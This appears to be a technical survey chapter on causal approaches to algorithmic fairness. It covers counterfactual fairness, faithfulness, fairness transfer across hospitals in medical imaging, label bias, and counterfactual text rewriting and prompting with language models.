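In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) showed that the group measure that can substitute for counterfactual fairness depends on how Y and V came to be associated in the data. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that V has no common cause with X or Y, which they find reasonable for attributes such as race. Under these assumptions, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only X*, so what the graph implies about X* also holds for the predictor. In the paths below, a dash stands for an arrow in either direction.

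With measurement error, the recorded label Y is an imperfect copy of the true label Ỹ, and V affects the recording. For example, Ỹ might be committing another crime and Y a crime that the police record and the courts prosecute, which can depend on race. The path is

X* – Ỹ → Y ← V.

The label Y is a collider on the path between the protected attribute V and X*, the part of the features that V does not affect. The path is therefore blocked, and X* is independent of V. A counterfactually fair predictor depends only on X*, so it satisfies demographic parity. It will usually violate equalized odds, because that criterion conditions on Y, which opens the path.

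With selection on the label, Y and V both affect who enters the dataset:

X* – Y → inclusion ← V.

As with the selected reviews, conditioning on Y blocks the path that selection opens, so the predictor satisfies equalized odds. In Anthis and Veitch's example, people with a disease are more likely to get laboratory tests, and getting tested also depends on socioeconomic status.

With selection on the predictors, X* itself affects inclusion, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances:

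Y – X* → inclusion ← V.

Here Y is independent of V given X*, so among people with the same X*, the label is equally common in both groups. This gives calibration only if the predictor keeps all the information X* has about Y. For example, giving everyone the same score is counterfactually fair, but that score can't be calibrated in both groups if the label is more common in one of them.

The pneumonia data in the running example fit selection on the label, because the researchers left out healthy women. But an anticausal task can have any of the three biases. Suppose 30% of women and 30% of men have pneumonia, and doctors record it in 90% of the sick men but only 60% of the sick women. A perfect detector flags 30% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity. Among patients recorded as healthy, however, it flags 15% of the women and 4% of the men, because more of these women are ill.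 Enforcing equalized odds on the recorded diagnoses would therefore penalize correct predictions. If an archive instead kept X-rays partly because of how clearly they showed the disease, calibration would be the appropriate measure.

### The experiment on income data

Anthis and Veitch also proved that counterfactual fairness need not reduce accuracy in an unbiased population. With selection on the label, the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest expected training loss is the best predictor in a population without that selection, provided P(Y) is the same in both populations. With selection on the predictors, this holds even if P(Y) differs. There is no such simple guarantee with measurement error, because the training labels are wrong.

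They tested the theory on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They simulated a protected attribute V that half of the people had, and made it affect the features by setting the recorded race to "Other" for 80% of that half. They used these data as the unbiased target, then introduced each bias separately.

The naive predictor used X and V. The counterfactually fair one ran the naive predictor twice, once with each value of V, and averaged the results, weighting each by that group's share of the target population. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target, followed by the fairness gaps of the counterfactually fair predictor.

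| Bias in training | Naive | Without V | Counterfactually fair | Trained on target | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 85.7 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

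In each row, the measure implied by the theory is close to zero and the other two are not. The gains in accuracy are small. Under selection on the label, the fair predictor was one percentage point more accurate than the naive predictor and only 0.1 points more accurate than the predictor without V. Because Anthis and Veitch simulated both the attribute and the biases, the experiment shows that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but not that real data follow any of these graphs.

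Averaging the probabilities for the two sexes also doesn't give the best fair score. In the running example, if an X-ray's signs of disease alone give a probability of 0.9, a predictor that uses sex gives 0.99 for a woman and 0.5 for a man. The simple average is 0.74, while averaging the log-odds would recover 0.9.

*CAFP* (2026) applies the same kind of averaging to existing models without a causal model. This can make a fair model unfair when the association isn't purely spurious. The insurer that uses both race and car colour treats drivers fairly, but averaging its predictions over race leaves an unfair predictor that depends on colour alone.

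### How much rests on faithfulness

The 2021 theorem on counterfactual invariance gave only a necessary condition. Anthis and Veitch can claim equivalence because they also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, so effects never cancel by coincidence. If a predictor used a feature that V influences, an open path would connect V to the prediction, and under faithfulness the two would be associated. A predictor that passes the right group test therefore can't be using such a feature.

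Training can produce exact cancellation, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance in nature. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a feature X = V + ε and a predictor X − V. V raises the prediction through X and lowers it directly by the same amount. A conditional penalty likewise pushes a network toward combinations of features in which V's influence disappears. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls violations of faithfulness "by no means pathological" for this reason.

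In Silva's example the cancellation is harmless if each person would have the same ε in either group. Another of his examples drops that assumption. Each person has a score they would get in group 0 and a score they would get in group 1. Both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The predictor standardizes the actual score within the person's group:

f = (X − μ_V) / σ_V.

The prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. But for a person whose prediction is 1, the prediction they would have received in the other group has a mean of ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The prediction is certain to stay the same only if ρ is 1, and no experiment can measure ρ because each person has a score in only one group.

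A common defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if one picks the parameters of a discrete causal model at random. Fawkes and Evans proved that, among discrete models that satisfy the required independences, those that are counterfactually invariant also have probability zero. The argument that makes faithfulness plausible is therefore also a reason not to infer counterfactual fairness from a group measure.

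*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) provides some evidence from trained networks. On CelebA and LFW, another set of face photographs, methods designed for group fairness did little to improve counterfactual fairness. The study concludes that faithfulness fails on these datasets. That inference is valid only if the methods also achieved group fairness and their criterion was the right one for the data.

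Without faithfulness, the implication still holds in one direction, so if the graph is right, a predictor that violates the matching measure can't be counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies this to a model of university admissions without confounding, where rejecting demographic parity also means rejecting counterfactual fairness. But a university that treats men and women alike within every department can still fail the test if sex affects which departments people apply to. Versions of counterfactual fairness that allow V to act along chosen causal paths avoid this problem.

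### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a simpler group measure. They proved that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that the background factors U are independent of V. They also proved that one can convert a predictor with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its output to be U and having a new predictor return U unchanged. By construction, changing V then doesn't affect the new predictor's output.

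Silva objects that the second proof treats a computed number as a real cause. If the causal model is fixed in advance, the standardized score is a counterexample, and one of Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark algorithms uses the same standardization. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result lets them build a causal model of their choice. A lender with that freedom could declare any predictor that satisfies demographic parity to be counterfactually fair, so the result can't serve as a check on the lender.

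Their first proof is narrower than the title suggests. Selection can make U and V dependent in the data. In the income experiment with selection on the label, the counterfactually fair predictor had a parity gap of 0.132.

### What it means to change someone's race

Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court wants to assess. A counterfactual white Bob might have white parents, or parents who were themselves born to white parents, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. They leave open which version to use. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider.

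Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem with counterfactuals about race is conceptual and not just practical. Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can work around this by sending employers identical CVs under different names. But if social practices and meanings constitute race, then race also shapes how people interpret the rest of a CV, and no two people can be identical in everything except race. On this view, deciding whether an action is discriminatory requires an account of what racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair.

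Kusner and colleagues treat race as shorthand for many specific changes, which may each be possible even if they are not all possible together. Others study the effect of perceived race. In a well-known experiment, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination.

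In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply to the claim that causal models can't represent discrimination. They compare race to the colour red, which covers more specific shades such as crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. In the same way, a model can change a person's race by changing the specific features that constitute it, and need not keep everything else the same. Researchers have to use moral and empirical argument to decide which features these are, and different choices can lead to different verdicts.

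People can also disagree about the causal model, and Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that this can lead them to disagree about how far a predictor violates the same criterion. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test that counts how many decisions switch from negative to positive, and how many from positive to negative, when V changes. Both counts depend on the causal graph used to generate the counterfactuals.

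These objections are much weaker when V is a scanner or a hospital's formatting, which someone could change. They also don't affect the robustness argument for separation, because it depends on how losses compare across existing groups, not on what would happen to anyone whose V changed.

### Consequences for the people affected

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues simulated a college using such criteria to choose among 100,000 applicants. Applicants' race affected their educational opportunities and therefore their test scores. The college saw only race and test score. Under counterfactual fairness, it had to admit every applicant with the same probability, however well prepared they were. Another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the disadvantaged group.

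The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. If their race had been different, they could have had a range of scores, and their average chance across those scores must equal their actual chance. No applicant has a higher chance, so each of those scores must give the same chance. If any score is possible, everyone in the other group therefore has that chance too. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the first group does as well.

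The conclusion doesn't follow if changing race would move every applicant's score by the same number of points, because the college could then use two cut-offs that differ by that amount. The law-school model that used unexplained parts of scores relies on an assumption of this kind. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. Silva adds that counterfactual fairness was meant to constrain predictions, and that a college can pursue diversity or other aims when it turns predictions into decisions.

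Features that V does not influence can always be used. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age. That would be fair by this criterion but would make little sense. A diagnosis based on X* is more sensible, because the usable features are the signs of the disease itself.

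## Fairness across hospitals (2020 to 2026)

The argument that separation makes a diagnostic model robust depends on P(X|Y,V) being the same in every hospital. Makar and D'Amour guaranteed this by drawing all their test sets from one collection, but real hospitals can differ in ways that change P(X|Y,V).

### Kinds of difference between hospitals

Castro and colleagues classified these differences by causal direction. In their account, a disease changes the patient's anatomy, and a scanner turns the anatomy into an image. Hospitals can differ at either step and in how common the disease is. If people assign the label by looking at the image, hospitals can also differ in how they assign it.

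| Kind of shift | Kind of task | What differs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Anticausal | How common the disease is | Correct for the new class frequencies |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | How the disease affects the body | None without strong assumptions about the change |
| Population | Causal | Patients' ages, habits or genes | Often none needed if the model fits well |
| Annotation | Causal | How people label the same image | Relabel some of the data |
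| Acquisition | Either | Scanner, resolution or protocol | Standardize the images, or learn features that don't depend on the scanner |

Unlike prevalence shifts, manifestation and acquisition shifts change P(X|Y), so a model with equal error rates for women and men in one hospital may have unequal error rates in another.

How patients enter a dataset can also distort comparisons between groups. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors order a biopsy only when a skin lesion looks suspicious. If doctors refer men for biopsy more readily than women, the harmless lesions in the data will look less suspicious in men. A model that treats equally suspicious lesions alike, regardless of sex, will then have a lower false-positive rate for men.

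### X-rays with a deliberate skew

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, measured how well neural networks could recognize patient characteristics from chest X-rays. In 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, the networks recognized sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and a body mass index of 30 or more with an AUROC of 0.91. For age, the AUROC was 0.72 in this group but 0.90 and 0.95 in two large public collections.

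The next experiment used training patients chosen so that one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. The most damaging choice was sex, where all the training patients of one sex had the disease and none of the other sex did. On test patients without this pattern, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on data without the skew. For pneumonia in the two public collections, it fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. A skew towards patients with pacemakers did no visible harm, but there were few such patients and the error bars were wide.

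Neither reweighting nor a conditional penalty can help with a skew this extreme, because the data lack some combinations of sex and disease. Jabbour and colleagues instead trained a network to recognize pneumonia in data without the skew, then trained only its last layer on the skewed heart failure data. When the skew was towards older patients, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so both figures are uncertain by about 0.1. The method also needs data on a related disease without the same skew, which a hospital with mostly older patients may not have.

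Shortcuts also arise without researchers introducing them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that models for diagnosing collapsed lungs did worse on two public datasets when images with drains were excluded. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so the models did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

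### Finding out what changed between two sites

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues studied natural differences between sites to learn whether a model that was fair at one site stayed fair at another and, if not, which part of the data had changed.

The tests are based on a causal graph with an added variable D for the site. An arrow from D to another variable means that the variable's distribution differs between sites even among patients with the same values of its direct causes. In the graph for skin disease, age and sex (V) influence the disease (Y), and all three influence the photographs (X). The tests therefore compare P(V), P(Y|V) and P(X|Y,V) between the two sites.

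To compare P(Y|V), for example, they train a classifier to guess a patient's site from age and sex. Patients who are unusual for their site get more weight, which gives both sites the same mix of ages and sexes. If a disease is still more common at one site, the site itself must affect the labels. The test for photographs also balances the diseases. A photograph contains too many numbers to compare directly, so they compare the outputs of a disease classifier. This means the test can't detect changes that don't affect those outputs.

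When Schrouff and colleagues compared random samples from a single site, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed many of the younger acne patients from one sample, the tests correctly detected changes in age and in the frequency of acne, and found no change in the photographs.

The skin model chose among 26 conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from 17 clinics in two US states and tested it on patients from Colombia and from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct condition was among its top three guesses.

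| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65 to 89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

The gap between age groups was about one percentage point in the United States, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand, so an audit in the United States would not have revealed the larger gaps elsewhere.

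All three parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, and three conditions differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed. For example, older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, typically had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. In the Australian and New Zealand data, 25 conditions differed in frequency, and biopsies had confirmed some of the labels.

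The accuracy in the table can change simply because one age group has more of the conditions that are hard to recognize. Accuracy within a single condition and age group is more informative because, for a fixed model, it depends only on P(X|Y,V). For seborrheic keratosis, the largest gap between age groups was 4 points in the United States and 32 points in Australia and New Zealand. Some of the groups were small, but a change this large suggests that P(X|Y,V) differed between the sites.

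More varied training data didn't solve the problem. When Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand patients to the training set, the age gap in Colombia for the model's first guess only fell from 11.5 points to 11.4.

### An equalized odds correction that backfired

Schrouff and colleagues' other task used intensive-care records from one medical centre in Boston. The model had to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the stay would exceed three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 in cardiac units, so the test was across units of one centre, not across hospitals. The task is not anticausal, because the length of stay comes after the features.

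In the general units, the model's accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions there to satisfy equalized odds across age groups, which cut the accuracy gap to 0.8 points and the equalized odds gap almost to zero. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points, because it compensated for errors the model made in the general units, and the model's errors in the cardiac units were different.

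The patients' ages, sexes, previous illnesses and treatments differed between the units. Most of these differences were probably caused by the reason for admission, which the model had no access to. The tests found no change in the laboratory results or in the length of stay given the other variables. This is weak evidence of stability, because a classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy, so few patients were comparable.

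Most remedies assume that only one part of the data changed. Correcting for label shift requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed. Methods that match features across sites and groups suit cases where only the images change. Another approach keeps only features that satisfy the conditions for fairness to transfer, but there may be no such features when several parts of the data change at once. In the intensive-care data, this approach would have produced a model that gave every patient the same prediction.

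Separation is less fragile than this suggests. As long as P(X|Y,V) stays fixed, changes in patient mix and disease frequency do not affect a model's equalized odds gap, even if both happen at once. A change in the images can widen the gap, and the skin photographs had changed at both foreign sites.

### When the disease looks different in one group

Separation has a greater downside when V affects the signs of disease, as with the heart condition in children and adults. Schrouff and colleagues give heart attacks in women and men as another example.

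Suppose a sign appears in the traces of 80% of adults with a heart condition, 50% of children with it, and 10% of healthy people of any age. A model that relies on the sign misses 20% of sick adults and 50% of sick children. It must also miss half of the sick adults to satisfy equalized odds at the same false-positive rate. It could do this by ignoring the traces of three in seven adults, chosen at random, and declaring a random tenth of them ill.

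The adjusted model would miss 50% of sick people in every hospital, whatever the mix of children and adults. The original would miss between 20% and 50%, depending on the mix, so it is less stable but never worse. The robustness argument for separation fails here, although the proof that separation keeps the risk constant still holds. Finding a sign that works in children would help more than the adjustment, even if the model then had to use the patient's age.

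### When one group is sicker

Groups can also differ in how severe their disease is. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe pneumonia and 50% of mild pneumonia in both sexes. In one hospital, 75% of the sick women and 25% of the sick men have severe disease, perhaps because women there come in later. The model detects 80% of the sick women and 60% of the sick men, although its detection rate is the same for women and men with equally severe disease. In a second hospital, where half of the sick patients of each sex have severe disease, it detects 70% of both.

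Enforcing equal detection rates in the first hospital could create a gap in the second. Suppose training makes the model more likely to flag men, so that it catches half of the sick men it used to miss. It then detects 80% of sick patients of both sexes in the first hospital, but 85% of sick men and 70% of sick women in the second. If the first hospital records severity, it can avoid creating this gap by comparing detection rates for women and men with equally severe disease.

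Differences in subtype have the same effect. The skin model's "other" category covers many rare conditions. The model's accuracy on this category was similar across age groups in the United States but not in Australia and New Zealand. This may be because the category contained different conditions there, in proportions that varied with age.

### When the labels are wrong more often in one group

A model can satisfy equalized odds on the recorded diagnoses and still repeat doctors' mistakes, as the example of doctors who overlook pneumonia in women showed. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness often acknowledge biased labels but rarely measure the bias.

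Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, studied attempts to make a model fairer using biased labels. They looked at whether scores were equally calibrated in both groups, not at equalized odds. In their causal graphs, the features cause the label, so the results don't carry over directly to anticausal prediction.

Mhasawade and colleagues use the example of a health programme that selects patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending. Spending is a biased stand-in for need, because Black patients in the United States have had less access to care and so spend less when equally ill. In synthetic records with the same size and structure as a real programme's data, Black patients had more chronic conditions but spent less than White patients with the same score from a model that didn't use race.

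This model seems to score White patients too low when judged by spending alone. Adding race as an input made spending about equal at the programme's referral threshold, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions, which reflect actual need more closely than spending does.

*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proved more generally that enforcing equal calibration on biased labels necessarily makes groups miscalibrated on the true labels. Researchers can detect this problem only if they have at least one label they trust. Mhasawade and colleagues used the number of chronic conditions as their trusted label, and left open how to identify a biased label without a trusted one.

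### When class frequencies change as well

A change in prevalence does less damage. Suppose a model misses 20% of sick people and flags 10% of healthy people, whatever their sex. If prevalence rises from 30% to 60%, the model's overall error rate rises from 13% to 16%, but it still satisfies equalized odds. It also does so after the usual correction for prevalence, if the correction changes every patient's odds by the same factor.

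The difficulty comes when prevalence changes by different amounts in women and men. Suppose 30% of each sex had pneumonia in the training data, but 50% of women and 20% of men have it at a new hospital. Correcting the scores separately for each sex turns a score of 0.5 into 0.70 for a woman and 0.37 for a man. The corrected scores are calibrated for both sexes but violate separation, as they must under the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Leaving the scores uncorrected preserves separation but underestimates the risk for women.

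### Fairness in six X-ray collections

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, made a much larger comparison. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The four tasks were to recognize an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, and an X-ray with no findings. For each task, they compared the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment across groups defined by age, race, sex, or race and sex together. Equalized odds requires this error rate and one other to be equal across groups.

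In the Boston data, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose internal features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. Several methods reduced these gaps with little loss of AUROC. In detecting an enlarged heart, for example, group DRO and an adversarial method nearly eliminated a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults.

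The improvement in fairness often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but models with a smaller fairness gap in Boston didn't consistently have a smaller gap elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative for five and only weakly positive for three. It was 0.98 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, and −0.50 when the task was detecting a collapsed lung and the attribute was sex and race combined.

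*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study, analyzes one such failure. A model trained on CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, wrongly classified women and men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness audit at Stanford could not have predicted that the error rate would rise more for women.

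These results show that fairness in one hospital is poor evidence of fairness in another, but they are not a clean test of the anticausal account. Yang and colleagues found that P(Y), P(X), P(Y|V) and P(X|V) all differed between collections. Whether equalized odds carries over depends on P(X|Y,V), which they didn't test and which could have stayed the same while the other four changed. They also chose the decision threshold separately for each dataset, which may explain part of the change in the gaps. In the Boston and Stanford collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which are partly effects of the image, so the image partly causes the labels.

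The earlier version also compared ways to choose a model before using it at a new hospital. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about V led to smaller gaps at the new site than choosing the model with the smallest gap in training. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ is too small for any rank test on 42 results. The test probably treated 1,000 resamples of the results as separate observations, so the size of the difference is better evidence than the p-value.

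The adversarial method that hides V from the features across all cases had the smallest average gap at new sites. This is unexpected because, in theory, V should be hidden only within each class when the task is anticausal. Yang and colleagues considered only models with close to the best AUROC, which excluded any that had discarded too many signs of disease, so the result may apply only to mild forms of the method. It is still evidence against assuming that the conditional penalty will work better in practice.

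Newer evidence on performance across sites mostly covers patients as a whole. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside hospitals, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most studies. Lower specificity means more false alarms, and an overall figure can't show which patients receive them.

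### The limits of fair representations

The adversarial method is an example of fair representation learning, which *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes as keeping the information a task needs while removing information about V.

The limits that Jones and colleagues proved apply when the test data match the training data. They hold partly because a representation φ(X) is computed from X, so it can't contain more information about the disease than X does. In the training hospital, the best predictor that uses φ(X) therefore can't beat the best predictor that uses X, for women or for men. Using φ(X) can improve predictions only when training data are limited or when the test hospital differs from the training hospital.

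Jones and colleagues argue that researchers should identify the source of bias in a dataset before choosing a method, and that common evaluation practices ignore differences between these sources. They also tested fair representations under distribution shift on several kinds of medical data, and say their results explain apparent contradictions in earlier studies. Studies that test a method only in the training hospital can miss its benefit in other hospitals.

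A representation that is fair for one task may be unfair for another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested representations on labels not used in training. On a set of health records, predictions of some weakly related labels violated demographic parity more when made from the representations than when made from the original data.

### Comparing groups of similar patients

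Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating causal assumptions before interpreting a difference between groups. Even when a dataset represents its population well, equal performance does not reliably indicate fairness if the groups differ in health. They suggest adding two things to the usual comparison: conditional independence tests, and performance estimates that weight patients to make the groups comparable.

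In the example of severe and mild pneumonia, the unadjusted detection rates were 80% for women and 60% for men. Weighting the patients so that half of each sex has severe disease gives 70% for both, so severity explains the whole gap. The women's later arrival may still be unfair, but the remedy would be earlier access to care, not a change to the model.

Weighting can't correct for selection unless someone has described how patients were selected. In the biopsy example, the gap in false positives arose because doctors referred men more readily, and the data omit the lesions they chose not to test. Pfohl and colleagues warn that in such cases both the ordinary comparison and the independence tests may be invalid unless researchers make explicit assumptions about how patients entered the data.

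## Shortcuts in language models and reward models (2023 to 2026)

A language model can try to rewrite a woman's biography, for example, so that it describes a man with the same career, but nobody can produce the X-ray that a patient would have had if the patient's sex were different. Since 2023, researchers have used such rewrites to train classifiers and to correct the predictions of language models that they can't retrain. They have also applied the causal theory to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

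### Training on rewritten text

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses the same anticausal graph as the work on reweighting. Its main example is clinical notes, where the label Y is the patient's condition and V is the caregiver who wrote the note. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognize a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition.

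If every caregiver wrote a note about every patient, style would carry no information about the condition. Feder and colleagues generate the missing notes and minimize the average loss over all versions,

(1/NK) · Σ_i Σ_v ℓ( f(x_i(v)), y_i ),

where N is the number of patients, K is the number of caregivers, and x_i(v) is patient i's note as caregiver v would have written it. With perfect rewrites and unlimited data, this is the loss under the idealized distribution, where Y and V are independent.

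Rewriting has the same aim as reweighting and avoids the large weights that make reweighting noisy. But its error bound has an extra term for how much the rewritten texts differ from what the caregivers would have written. Adding patients doesn't reduce that term unless it also improves the rewrites.

Good rewrites need information about the patient. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that imitates this caregiver may invent blood pressure readings for other patients, mistaking a fact about the patients for a habit of the writer. Feder and colleagues therefore matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results. They worked with numerical representations of the notes. To estimate patient i's final note by caregiver v, they took an earlier note about patient i and added the change between the earlier and final notes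 of a similar patient j, whose final note v had written:

x_i(v) = x_i,earlier + (x_j,final − x_j,earlier).

This assumes that the change of caregiver would have had the same effect on both patients' notes.

On notes from a different source, the method raised precision in recognizing clinical conditions by more than 7 percentage points over ordinary training, and recall by more than 8. It also did better than reweighting, an MMD penalty, IRM and group DRO. It brought no improvement on notes from the original source. A second test used restaurant reviews, where V was whether the review mentioned food. When V was spuriously correlated with the rating, accuracy was 75% with rewrites, 68% with reweighting and 64% with ordinary training. Asking a language model for more examples, without using the causal graph, lowered accuracy to 62%.

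Feder and colleagues warned in a 2021 survey that automatic rewriting can introduce new spurious correlations. The requested change may also be ambiguous. Rewriting a text for a different country could mean changing only the spelling or also changing its subject, depending on whether location influences meaning.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, found that models trained on rewrites that change the features responsible for the label relied only on the features the editors had changed and neglected other useful ones. Rewriting V can instead teach a model to ignore label-relevant features if the rewrite accidentally alters them while the label stays the same.

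### Varying the attribute in a prompt

Most people who use a large language model can't retrain it. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, proposed out-of-context prompting for these users. The user asks the model to rewrite a text to hide V, rewrite it again with a randomly chosen value of V, and then predict the label. In most of their tests, Cotta and Maddison repeated this three times and took the majority answer.

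The rewriting prompts also specify what must stay the same. Like the choice of penalty, this depends on the causal graph, and for anticausal data it is the label. The true label is unknown at this stage, so Cotta and Maddison used the model's own guess. A wrong guess could therefore distort the rewrite.

One task was to tell nurses from surgeons in short biographies. For each occupation, the gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model gave a particular answer. The table shows the larger of the two gaps.

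| Model | Ordinary prompt | Request to avoid stereotypes | Out-of-context prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.160 | 0.184 | 0.102 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.104 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.166 | 0.168 | 0.064 |

Each gap comes from 200 biographies, about 50 for each combination of occupation and gender, so it is uncertain by roughly 0.05. The results across tasks are stronger evidence, since out-of-context prompting reduced the gap in 23 of 27 combinations of model and task, compared with 14 for the best alternative prompt. On average, out-of-context prompting changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by no more than 0.05.

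### Averaging predictions over edits

Cotta and Maddison did not work out the best way to combine the predictions for different rewrites. Matton and colleagues did so for the anticausal graph. An editor, which can be another language model, produces one version of the text for each value of V. The prediction is a weighted average,

f(x) = Σ_v w_v(x) · m(x(v)),

where x(v) is the version with V set to v, m is the language model's probability that Y = 1, and the weights add up to 1. The set of edited versions is the same whatever value of V the original text had, so V can affect the result only through the weights.

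The target is P(Y=1|X*), the best risk-invariant predictor. By the law of total probability,

P(Y=1|X*) = Σ_v P(V=v|X*) · P(Y=1|X*, V=v).

If the model has learned the training distribution correctly, its predictions for the edited versions equal the last factor. The optimal weights are therefore P(V=v|X*), how often each value of V accompanied these label-relevant features in training.

Suppose V has two values, a and b, and that a occurred in 95% of training cases with Y = 1 and 5% of those with Y = 0. For one text, the label-relevant features alone give a probability of 0.7. As in the X-ray example, V shifts the log-odds by a constant, here log 19 in either direction. The model's prediction is therefore 0.98 for the version with a and 0.11 for the version with b. Equal weights give an average of 0.54. The optimal weight for a is

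0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68,

which leaves 0.32 for b, and the weighted average is 0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.11 = 0.70. The table repeats the calculation for other texts.

| Probability given X* | Version with a | Version with b | Equal weights | Optimal weight for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
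| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Equal weights rank the texts correctly because stronger evidence from X* raises the prediction for both versions. This is true of any weights that are the same for every text, so in theory they all achieve the AUROC of the best risk-invariant predictor. However, the predicted probabilities are wrong. For example, the prediction is 0.66 for a text whose probability should be 0.9.

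### Estimating and checking the weights

The user of a language model doesn't have its training data and so can't count how often each value of V occurred. But a language model also assigns a probability to the text itself. If a usually accompanies a certain kind of content, the version with a should be the more probable text. In symbols,

P(x(v)) = P(X*, V=v) · P(exact wording | X*, V=v).

If the wording factor is the same for every version, it cancels when we divide each version's probability by the total, which gives the optimal weights. The calculation requires edits that are equally natural for every value of V, since an awkward edit would get too little weight. It also requires the model's text probabilities and its classifications to reflect the same training data.

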